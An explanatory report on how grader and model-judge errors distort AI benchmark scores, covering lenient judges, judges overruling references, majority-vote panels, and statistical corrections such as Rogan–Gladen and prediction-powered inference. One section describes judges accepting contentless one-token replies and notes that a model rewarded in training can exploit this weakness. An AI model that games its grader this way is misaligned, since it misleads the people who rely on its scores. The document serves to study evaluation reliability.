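In *GTBench* (2026), a model judge gave GPT-5 a score of 82% in graph theory, and human experts gave it 81%. The two scores were not as close for the other models tested. On individual proofs, the judge agreed with two of the experts about as well as those experts agreed with each other.

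### Vague answers get the benefit of the doubt

Even with a reference answer, a judge has to decide how closely an answer must match it. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), an early study of these errors, used a simple task to separate the judges' mistakes from ambiguity. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and the judges compared the answers with short reference answers. Individual human graders agreed with the human majority verdict about 98.5% of the time.

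GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of answers that were too unspecific. For Llama-3 70B, the figures were 96.6% and 23.3%. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs apart from Lady Jane Grey, and the answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counted as wrong because it doesn't specify which Edward, Mary or Elizabeth. Many readers would accept that answer, so part of the judges' leniency is a disagreement about how specific an answer must be, which clearer grading instructions might settle.

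Thakur and colleagues also estimated which way each judge leans when it is unsure. In their model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise answers "correct" with probability P_+, whatever the truth. The false-positive rate is then:

FPR = (1 − P_c) × P_+

GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P_+ of 0.69, which gives an FPR of about 9%. Llama-2 70B had a P_c of 0.66 and a P_+ of 0.99, which gives an FPR of about 34%. All but one of the judges listed had a P_+ above 0.5, so most leaned toward accepting. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures are useful now mainly because later studies found the same tendency.

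*RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark of how well models remember what users tell them, used DeepSeek-R1 as its judge. The judge could label an answer correct, incomplete, overinformative or wrong. A manual review found errors in 96 of its verdicts (6.2%). The judge had labeled 21 wrong answers correct and another 11 overinformative, usually because it misjudged whether an answer preserved the main point of the reference. It had labeled a further 30 wrong answers incomplete, which does not inflate scores if the benchmark counts incomplete answers as failures.

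### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge may also ignore the reference answer when it contradicts what the judge learned in training. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced the tiger Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an actor. A judge that follows its instructions should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

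The team ran 13 judges on four sets of questions. The effect was largest on science questions with a randomly chosen replacement:

| Judge | Accepts the real answer, against the altered reference | Rejects the answer that matches the altered reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 25.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 1.2% |

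The same conflict made GPT-4o too strict and Qwen-2.5-72B too lenient. GPT-5 mostly followed the reference, and its overall accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every set of questions. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop in accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2 points. In the Mowgli case, the judge noted in its written reasoning that the reference was wrong, then rejected the answer that matched it.

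Real benchmarks rarely contain references as absurd as Bing Russell, but facts change after a judge's training ends, and some reference answers are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an established benchmark and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. A judge that overrules such a reference may well reach the right verdict, but the judges in their experiments more often followed wrong references and rejected correct answers. They did so less often when the reference belonged to a completely different question.

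### Replies that contain no answer

Some judges accept replies with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the reference answer and a reply such as a lone punctuation mark, and asked whether the reply matched the reference. They tried ten such replies on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to general knowledge.

LLaMA3-70B accepted 81% of these replies on average, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67%. In the worst combinations of reply and question set, their rates reached 95% and 91%. Proprietary models accepted fewer. GPT-4o accepted 15% on average and 54% at worst, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and 58%, and OpenAI's o1 6% and 37%.

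The judges may have graded the reference answer instead of the reply. Thakur and colleagues suggested this explanation after seeing some judges accept the replies "Yes" and "Sure". Another finding by Zhao and colleagues fits it. When they left the question out of the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero, perhaps because the judge no longer had a problem to solve and could only compare the two texts. On open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

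These rates don't apply to ordinary wrong answers, since a model under test seldom replies with just a punctuation mark. They matter more when a model can be rewarded for exploiting the judge's weaknesses, as in training. Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training a small judge on 20,000 additional examples of replies with no real content, which lowered its acceptance rate for such replies to 0.1% on average.

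### Why high agreement can hide leniency

Developers often justify a judge by reporting how frequently it agrees with people. If most of the answers are correct, a judge can have a high agreement rate while accepting most of the wrong ones.

In a study of programming feedback, *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that model judges accepted wrong answers. They had 14 language models write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, to help the students fix them. The same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labeled the comments from six of the models, and the work for five of those six took an estimated 200 hours.

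The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones, so their FPR was above 75%. Their overall accuracy looked high because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. The prompt may have encouraged agreement, since it presented the comments as a teaching assistant's, although it did warn that they might be invalid.

The table shows what happens to a judge with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 75% when it grades 1,000 answers:

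| Correct answers | Agreement with the experts | κ | Pass rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 925 | 91% | 0.24 | 94.4% | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 61% | 0.21 | 85.5% | 35.5 points |
| 200 | 39% | 0.10 | 79.2% | 59.2 points |

In the first row, the judge misses three quarters of the wrong answers but agrees with the experts 91% of the time. A program that accepted every answer would agree with them 92.5% of the time. The problem shows up in kappa because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Developers who check a judge on easy questions and then use it on a hard benchmark move from the first row toward the last, so the agreement they measured no longer applies.

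Agreement can also be higher for a judge that misses more errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most errors in the study, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid comments, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. With 7.5% of comments invalid, those rates give an agreement of about 82%, well below that of the more lenient judge in the first row. If half the comments were invalid, Gemini's agreement would be 69% and the lenient judge's 61%.

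Thakur and colleagues likewise warn against relying on simple agreement between judges and humans. They report that judges with more than 90% agreement could still give scores more than 10 points away from the human scores. This can't happen on a single set of answers, because each disagreement shifts the score by at most one answer. The claim can hold only if the agreement is an average over several tested models and the gap is for one of them.

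A high kappa shows agreement only on the kinds of answers in the sample. Qwen2.5-72B reached a kappa of 0.88 with human graders on ordinary answers, but it accepted two thirds of the contentless replies.

### Voting and vetoes

Taking a majority vote among several judges is a poor remedy if most of them are biased in the same direction. In the programming study, a majority vote of all 14 models rejected just 19.2% of the invalid comments.

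Jain and colleagues therefore used a "minority veto", which counted a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges rated it invalid. The share of invalid comments rejected rose to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Across the six labeled models, the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments was 4.8 percentage points with majority voting and 2.8 with the veto.

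Missing verdicts also affected the veto less than they affected majority voting. Almost 10% of the verdicts were unusable at first, mostly because a judge had not followed the required format. Majority voting on these raw data produced an error of up to 14.8 points, while the veto's results barely changed.

The drop from 4.8 to 2.8 overstates the improvement. The veto still accepted 69% of the invalid comments, and the error in the score stayed low mainly because so few comments were invalid. If half had been invalid, the same error rates would have overstated the valid share by about 32 points. Jain and colleagues also needed the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so that threshold might work less well on other tasks. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule can catch them. Correcting the scores statistically worked better than any vote.

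Shared mistakes limit juries on other tasks as well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper alternative. One decision model made 92 errors on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions by rubric. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict in 56% of their attempts at those cases, about twice the 27.5% expected if they had erred independently. The median verdict of the three did not beat the best single judge on any dataset where the researchers compared them, though this test slightly favors the single judge because the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

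### What a reference answer and a stronger judge can fix

Giving the judge a correct reference answer removes most of the leniency. On the solar-cell questions, it cut Claude Opus 5.5's false-positive rate from 11.1% to 0.1%, and Claude then ranked all six systems in the right order. In the finance study, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with expert answers could judge answers better than GPT-4o without them.

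A model can also write the reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues tested answers that GPT-4o had written and experts had confirmed as correct. Average agreement across the five judges was 0.61 when they were given these references, 0.69 when given the experts' own answers, and 0.46 when given no reference. It fell to 0.21 when the references were deliberately wrong. Checking a model's answers still takes expert time, but less than writing new ones.

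The strength of the judge matters even when it has a reference. Given the same solar-cell answers and references, the two Qwen judges accepted 10% and 17% of the wrong answers, at least a hundred times Claude's rate. Proof grading also seems to need expensive judges. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* cites earlier work in which frontier models judged proofs well, but they were too expensive to use on a benchmark as large as the paper's. It found the cheaper judges either too inaccurate or biased toward certain models, and dropped its plan to use proof problems.

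References help less when a question has many acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on the same 500 pairs with different material in its prompt. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones, was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of the last gain was automatic, because a correct answer in this test repeated the reference.

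The paper also tested reference-based judging on 310 summaries, where a good summary can differ greatly from the reference. With a reference, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. *RefGrader* got better results for proofs by giving the judge several reference solutions, which allows for more than one valid approach.

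### Judges that are too strict

Some judges with reference answers make the opposite mistake. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of human raters:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

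The judge's false-positive rate was only about 3%, but it rejected 15% of the correct answers, often because they lacked detail. As a result, GPT-4o's score was almost 10 points too low. The judge agreed with humans 88% of the time, close to the 91% for the far too lenient judge in the first row of the earlier table.

A strict judge can also distort comparisons. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether a model recalls a fact more easily when given the first token of the answer, usually a word or part of one, as a hint. In a human check, 13 of the judge's 14 errors were rejections of correct answers. For example, the judge rejected "1776" when the reference answer was July 4, 1776, and "114,000" when it was 114,194. Nine of the 13 rejected answers came from the model with the hint, so the judge's errors did not inflate the hint's measured benefit in most of the languages tested, and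 may have reduced it in some.

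## How grader errors change a measured pass rate

A grader's mistakes can raise or lower a score. The direction and size of the change depend on the grader's false-positive rate, its false-negative rate, and how often the model is right.

### The expected pass rate

Suppose a model gets a share θ of its attempts right. The grader accepts a share TPR of those correct attempts, which contributes θ·TPR to the pass rate. It also accepts a share FPR of the incorrect ones, which contributes (1 − θ)·FPR. The expected pass rate p is the sum:

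p = θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR

Subtracting θ gives the bias, the amount by which the score overstates the true success rate:

bias = (1 − θ)·FPR − θ·(1 − TPR)

The first term is wrong passes as a share of all attempts, and the second is wrong failures as a share of all attempts. As a model improves, it makes fewer incorrect attempts that could pass and more correct ones that could fail, so the bias falls. It reaches zero at a crossover point:

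θ* = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

Grader errors raise the measured pass rate when the true pass rate is below the crossover θ*, and lower it when the true pass rate is above θ*. If a grader never rejects correct work, θ* is 100%, so its errors can only inflate the score.

The table compares two graders. The lenient one accepts all correct attempts and 25% of incorrect ones. The other accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this second pair of rates as its main example. The second grader's crossover, where the measured pass rate equals the true one, is at 75%.

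| True success rate θ | Lenient grader: pass rate | Bias | Grader erring both ways: pass rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.75% | +23.75 | 33% | +28 |
| 20% | 40% | +20 | 42% | +22 |
| 50% | 62.5% | +12.5 | 60% | +10 |
| 80% | 85% | +5 | 78% | −2 |

Wrong passes inflate the scores of weak models the most. When a model's true success rate is 5%, more than four in five of the lenient grader's passes are wrong. Scores on a new, hard benchmark are therefore especially vulnerable to this error.

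Both graders also make progress look slower than it is. When a model's true success rate rises 60 points, from 20% to 80%, its measured pass rate rises only 45 points with the lenient grader and 36 with the other. The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is less than one for any imperfect grader. METR, however, found weak evidence that test scores rose faster than maintainers' scores. Fixed error rates can't produce that pattern, so if it is real, the tests' error rates must have changed from one model to the next.

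When Claude Opus 5.5 graded the solar-cell answers without a reference, its errors mostly canceled out because its crossover, about 27%, was close to the systems' true success rate of 20.4%. At the same error rates, it would score a system that is right 80% of the time at about 58%.

### From the wrong share of passes to the false-positive rate

Studies of coding benchmarks mostly publish the wrong share of passes, but the bias formula needs the FPR. Let w be the wrong share of passes. The right passes are then (1 − w)·p of all attempts, and they also equal θ·TPR. The wrong passes are w·p of all attempts, out of 1 − θ incorrect ones. So:

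θ = (1 − w)·p / TPR

FPR = w·p / (1 − θ)

The top score in *SWE-ABS* is a pass rate of 78.8%. If one in five of those passes is wrong and no correct attempt fails, the true success rate is 0.8 × 78.8%, or about 63%. Wrong passes then make up 15.8% of all attempts and incorrect attempts make up 37%, so the false-positive rate is 15.8 / 37, or about 43%.

If the tests also rejected 10% of the correct attempts, θ would be 70% and the FPR 53%. Assuming that the tests rejected no correct attempts therefore gives the lowest FPR that fits the published figures.

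The same conversion changes how Yao and colleagues' audit of passing attempts looks:

| Benchmark | Wrong share of passes | Success rate after the audit | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 74.4% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 18.2% | 52.9% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 29.2% | 36.4% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 25.8% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 53.6% | 16.5% | 23% |

The share of passes that were wrong varies sevenfold across the benchmarks, mostly because the models were right more often on some than on others. The implied FPR hardly varies, as the tests caught roughly three quarters of the incorrect attempts on each benchmark.

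Some of this regularity may be luck, since SWE-Marathon has only two tasks and the audit contains errors. The calculation also ignores correct solutions marked as failures, which are common on Pro, so Pro's true FPR is probably higher than 24%. Still, the fourfold difference between Pro and Verified in the share of passes that are wrong is not evidence that Pro's tests are four times as lenient.

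### Why a high false-positive rate goes unnoticed

An FPR of 43% means that the tests pass almost half of the incorrect patches, but the results don't make this obvious. Of every 100 attempts in the example, 63 are correct and pass, 21 are incorrect and fail, and 16 are incorrect and pass. The developer sees 79 passes and 21 failures. All 21 failures are genuine, so anyone who checks them will conclude that the tests work well.

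The 16 wrong passes are mixed in with 63 right ones, so a reviewer who opens one passing patch at random has about a four in five chance of picking a correct one. If the patch is wrong, its fault is one the tests missed. The grader's overall accuracy also looks respectable, at 84 correct verdicts out of 100.

To calculate the FPR, someone has to find the incorrect solutions that passed and add them to the known failures. Few benchmark teams do this routinely, because it requires a stricter standard than their existing tests.

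### Comparing two models

If a grader has the same error rates for two models, it shrinks the gap between them but keeps them in the right order:

p_A − p_B = (TPR − FPR)·(θ_A − θ_B)

If a grader has the same error rates for every model and accepts correct work more often than incorrect work, measured pass rates rank models in the same order as their true pass rates, apart from random variation. Error rates that differ between models can reverse that order. When a grader never rejects correct work, a model's measured failure rate is (1 − θ)·(1 − FPR), where θ is its true pass rate and FPR is the share of its incorrect work that the grader accepts. The measured failure rate therefore falls if the model makes fewer mistakes or if the grader misses a larger share of them.

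Strengthening the tests in *SWE-ABS* reversed the order of the top two agents. TRAE led live-SWE-agent by 78.8% to 77.4% on the original tests but trailed it by 62.2% to 65.4% on the strengthened ones. If the strengthened tests are right, the original tests had a false-positive rate of about 44% for TRAE and 35% for live-SWE-agent. That difference was enough to turn TRAE's 3.2-point deficit into a 1.4-point lead.

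A difference in the grader's false-positive rate between two models distorts their comparison more when the models are weaker. A 10-point difference shifts the gap between their measured pass rates by 2 points if both models have a true success rate of 80%, and by 8 points if both have a true success rate of 20%.

Model judges can cause larger reversals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) had judges grade two small models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 38 points on Qwen's answers but by only 9 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

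A judge that agrees closely with people can still bias a comparison between systems. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a standard significance test using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 reported a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, when it should do so only 5% of the time. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't help, because it covers chance variation in the judge's verdicts but not the judge's bias.

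### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can solve the pass-rate formula for θ. Rearranging gives p = FPR + θ·(TPR − FPR), and therefore:

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where an imperfect test gives a misleading count of how many people have a disease. Their version uses sensitivity, which is the TPR, and specificity, which is 1 − FPR:

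θ̂ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The hat on θ means it is an estimate. In practice, evaluators estimate the two error rates from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both the grader and people have scored.

Suppose a judge accepts 600 of 1,000 answers. People then mark another 200 answers from the same model and find 100 correct and 100 incorrect. The judge had accepted 90 of the correct ones and 30 of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7. The corrected score is:

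θ̂ = (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

A confidence interval for this figure has to include the uncertainty in all three inputs. With n judged answers, m₁ correct calibration answers and m₀ incorrect ones, the approximate variance is:

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + θ̂²·sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − θ̂)²·spec(1 − spec)/m₀] / (sens + spec − 1)²

In the example, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00024, 0.000225 and 0.000525. They add up to 0.00099, and dividing by 0.36 gives 0.00275. The standard error is the square root of that, 5.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. Here that moves the lower end to 39%.

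An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 60%, with an interval from 57% to 63%. That interval is much narrower than the corrected one, but it excludes the corrected score of 50%. In 10,000 simulated evaluations with these error rates and sample sizes, Lee and colleagues found that the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did, except near the crossover.

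About three quarters of the variance in the example comes from the calibration sample. Even if the judge marked a million more answers, the interval would still run from 41% to 59%, so narrowing it much further would require more human labels.

### When the denominator is small

The denominator of the correction, TPR − FPR, measures how well the grader separates correct attempts from incorrect ones. Statisticians call it Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect attempts at the same rate.

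Dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs. With the example's J of 0.6, a one-point error in the pass rate moves the corrected score by 1.7 points. The judges in Jain and colleagues' programming study had a TPR of about 96% and an FPR of about 75%, which gives a J of 0.21, so the same error would move the score by almost 5 points. If a judge gave the right verdict on only 60% of both correct and incorrect answers, the 200 labels in the example would leave an interval of plus or minus 37 points.

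Errors in the estimated FPR are just as damaging, and evaluators often have few incorrect answers to estimate it from. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalog. For the film catalog MovieLens, it estimated the judge's specificity from three labeled items. Three of the four corrected rates were negative, which is impossible.

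*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used more labels, 48 cases per arm, to correct the scores in two arms of an experiment. The corrected difference was still inconclusive, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the paper does not present it as a headline result.

The correction works well with an accurate judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. In the calibration sample, the judge correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its J was 0.84. If such a judge called 20% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would also be about 20%, because that rate is close to the judge's crossover. If it called 5% similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%, so even a good judge can require a large relative correction.

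### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the grader's net error directly. People mark a random sample of the answers from the model under test. The evaluator compares their pass rate with the grader's on that sample and subtracts the difference from the grader's pass rate on the remaining answers:

θ̂ = (grader's pass rate on the large set) − (grader's pass rate on the sample − human pass rate on the sample)

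In the worked example, the judge accepted 120 of the 200 sampled answers, or 60%, while people accepted 50%, so the judge's pass rate was 10 points too high. Subtracting those 10 points from its 60% pass rate on the large set gives 50%. PPI, which never divides by J, gives the same estimate as before, but with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 6.8 points instead of 10.3.

A variant called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the grader. It starts from the human pass rate on the sample and adjusts it:

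θ̂ = (human pass rate on the sample) + λ·(grader's pass rate on the large set − grader's pass rate on the sample)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimize the variance. For a useless grader, λ is close to zero, which leaves the human result nearly unchanged. In the example, λ is about 0.52, and the interval narrows to plus or minus 5.7 points.

Averaging the 200 human labels, without using the judge, estimates the pass rate to within plus or minus 6.9 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise, even though it uses the same labels plus 1,000 judge verdicts. Its main advantage is that the calibration labels can come from other models' answers, if the judge has the same error rates on those answers as on the tested model's.

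PPI needs labels for the model under test because the net error depends on θ. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the judge from the example on a model with a true success rate of 75%. The net error is zero at this rate, the judge's crossover, so PPI subtracts nothing. If the evaluator reused that correction for a second model with a true success rate of 50%, its score would stay at 60%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would return 50% because it uses the two error rates separately. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, and their simulations show PPI becoming biased when the two success rates differ.

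Evaluators can also use PPI when the grader is a program. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used it to correct reasoning scores for the errors of a parser that extracted answers from models' replies. Because these errors could differ between models and tasks, the paper used separate human labels for each combination of model, task and set-up.

### How the methods compare

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in large samples, PPI always has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They ran simulations with 2,000 answers, of which people had labeled about 20, 100 or 200. All the corrections reduced the average bias, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained noticeably biased with only 20 labels. When the judge gave the right verdict on 60% of correct answers and 60%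 of incorrect ones, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

They then tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and each method used human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons, about 41 to 49 labels. The true win rates were close to 50%.

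| Method | Width of the 90% interval | How often it contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | Not comparable | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and models |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points | Slightly more than 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points | About 90% |

An interval 76 points wide can't show whether a model usually wins or usually loses. The judges had J values between 0.14 and 0.46, well into the range where the correction is unstable.

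PPI++ did far better, but it may not have improved on the human labels alone. By the usual formula, the average of 41 to 49 labels has a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide. The judges' grades apparently added little information to the labels.

Chen and colleagues also describe a method that is as precise as PPI++ in large samples and easier to explain. The evaluator uses the human labels to estimate the share of correct answers among those the judge accepted and among those it rejected. In the worked example, 90 of 120 accepted answers are correct (75%), as are 10 of 80 rejected answers (12.5%). The judge accepted 60% of the large set and rejected 40%, so the estimate is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5%, which is again 50%.

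Plain PPI can fail badly when a judge's numerical scores don't match the human scale. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested it on a benchmark of human preferences with 100 labels. Plain PPI had a mean squared error of 0.495, or a typical error of about 70 percentage points, compared with less than 4 points for the human labels alone. With the scores rescaled to fit the labels, the mean squared error was only about 2% lower than with the labels alone.

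*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) instead estimates θ, the TPR and the FPR together, and limits the two error rates to ranges that are plausible given the labeled data. This adds a little bias but prevents a few unlucky labels from producing absurd error rates. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

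Corrections are less dependable for comparisons between models. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the uncorrected result put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one shared set of error rates to both models put it 33 points behind. With separate labels for each model, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, and its interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

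### How many human labels a correction takes

The number depends on the precision required and on the judge. The table shows how many labels would give a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points for a model that is right half the time, assuming unlimited judge verdicts:

| Method | Judge with TPR 90%, FPR 30% | Judge with TPR 95%, FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 384 | 384 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels split evenly | 640 | 90 |
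| PPI | 292 | 77 |
| PPI++ | 240 | 73 |

An interval of plus or minus 10 points needs a quarter as many labels as one of plus or minus 5 points. A useful correction therefore needs between a few dozen and several hundred labels, and improving the judge can reduce that number more than choosing a better formula.

Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, with the weaker judge in the table and a pass rate of 30%. This case is favorable because the judge's FPR is also 30%, so the pass rate corrects to a true success rate of zero. Roughly half of the interval then falls below zero, and the method cuts that half off. For a model that is right half the time, 200 labels leave an interval at least 18 points wide.

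They also worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is better than using the same number of labels for direct human grading. For the correction to be better, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right more than about 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the correction is better only if the model's true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

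Questions with definite answers gave similar results. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and tested model. The Rogan–Gladen correction needed fewer labels than direct grading for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to which judges reduced the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as grading GPT-5.5 directly. About 80% of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate as Claude Sonnet 5. The largest saving came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where direct grading needed 1.45 times as many labels as correcting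 the judge's verdicts.

These comparisons leave out the cost of finding enough incorrect answers. If a model is right 80% of the time, people have to mark about 500 answers to find 100 incorrect ones. Judge verdicts also cost money. Choi and colleagues calculated that, for the six favorable pairs, the correction saves money only if a human label costs more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair.

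PPI++ is a safer choice because it can fall back on the human labels. Arawjo gives a formula for how many ordinary labels its result is worth:

effective labels = L / (1 − ρ²·(1 − L/N))

L is the number of human labels, N is the total number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the worked example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels are equivalent to about 291. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using if its ρ² is below 0.2.

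Arawjo also recommends 30 or more labels for each model or condition, and no fewer than 15. With that many labels, the statistics are trustworthy but still imprecise. For a model that is right half the time, 30 labels alone give an interval of plus or minus 18 percentage points, and adding the judge from the example could narrow that only to about 14.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a test that combined 30 human annotations with verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet to measure how many of the top four search results were relevant. Adding the verdicts reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human annotations would have achieved alone.

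The labeled answers must be a random sample of the ones being scored, and nobody should have used them to develop the judge. If a researcher rewrites the judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes on the sample, the judge will do better on those answers than on others, and the correction will be too small. Labeling only the cases that look suspicious also gives a misleading estimate of the error rates.

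Evaluators without a good judge can still make direct grading more efficient. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in one large group, which was then undersampled.

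## Why the false-positive rate depends on the model and on the number of attempts

The false-positive rate is the share of a particular model's wrong answers that the grader passes, so it can change with a new model or further training. Correcting one model's score with labels from another model's answers works only if the grader errs equally often on both, and often it doesn't. Repeated attempts add a separate problem, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

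### Stronger models make mistakes that graders miss

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured the FPR of the original HumanEval tests for 17 models, using the larger EvalPlus test suite as the reference standard. The FPR rose almost steadily with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The ten models tested on MBPP showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail on almost any input, while a strong model's fail only on unusual ones.

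The programs came from an earlier study that seems to report the opposite. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a paper first known as "Inference Scaling fLaws", found that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. But their charts show the wrong share of passes, which can fall while the FPR rises. The table combines Iyengar's two extreme FPRs with success rates that I have made up for illustration:

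| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (assumed) | 10% | 85% |
| FPR | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong passes per 100 attempts | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Wrong share of passes | 12% | 5% |

A smaller share of the strong model's passes are wrong because it makes few mistakes, but wrong passes still add more points to its score than to the weak model's. If both models had the same false-positive rate, the weak model would gain more. A rate that rises with ability could also explain why METR found test scores growing faster than maintainers' scores, if that trend is real.

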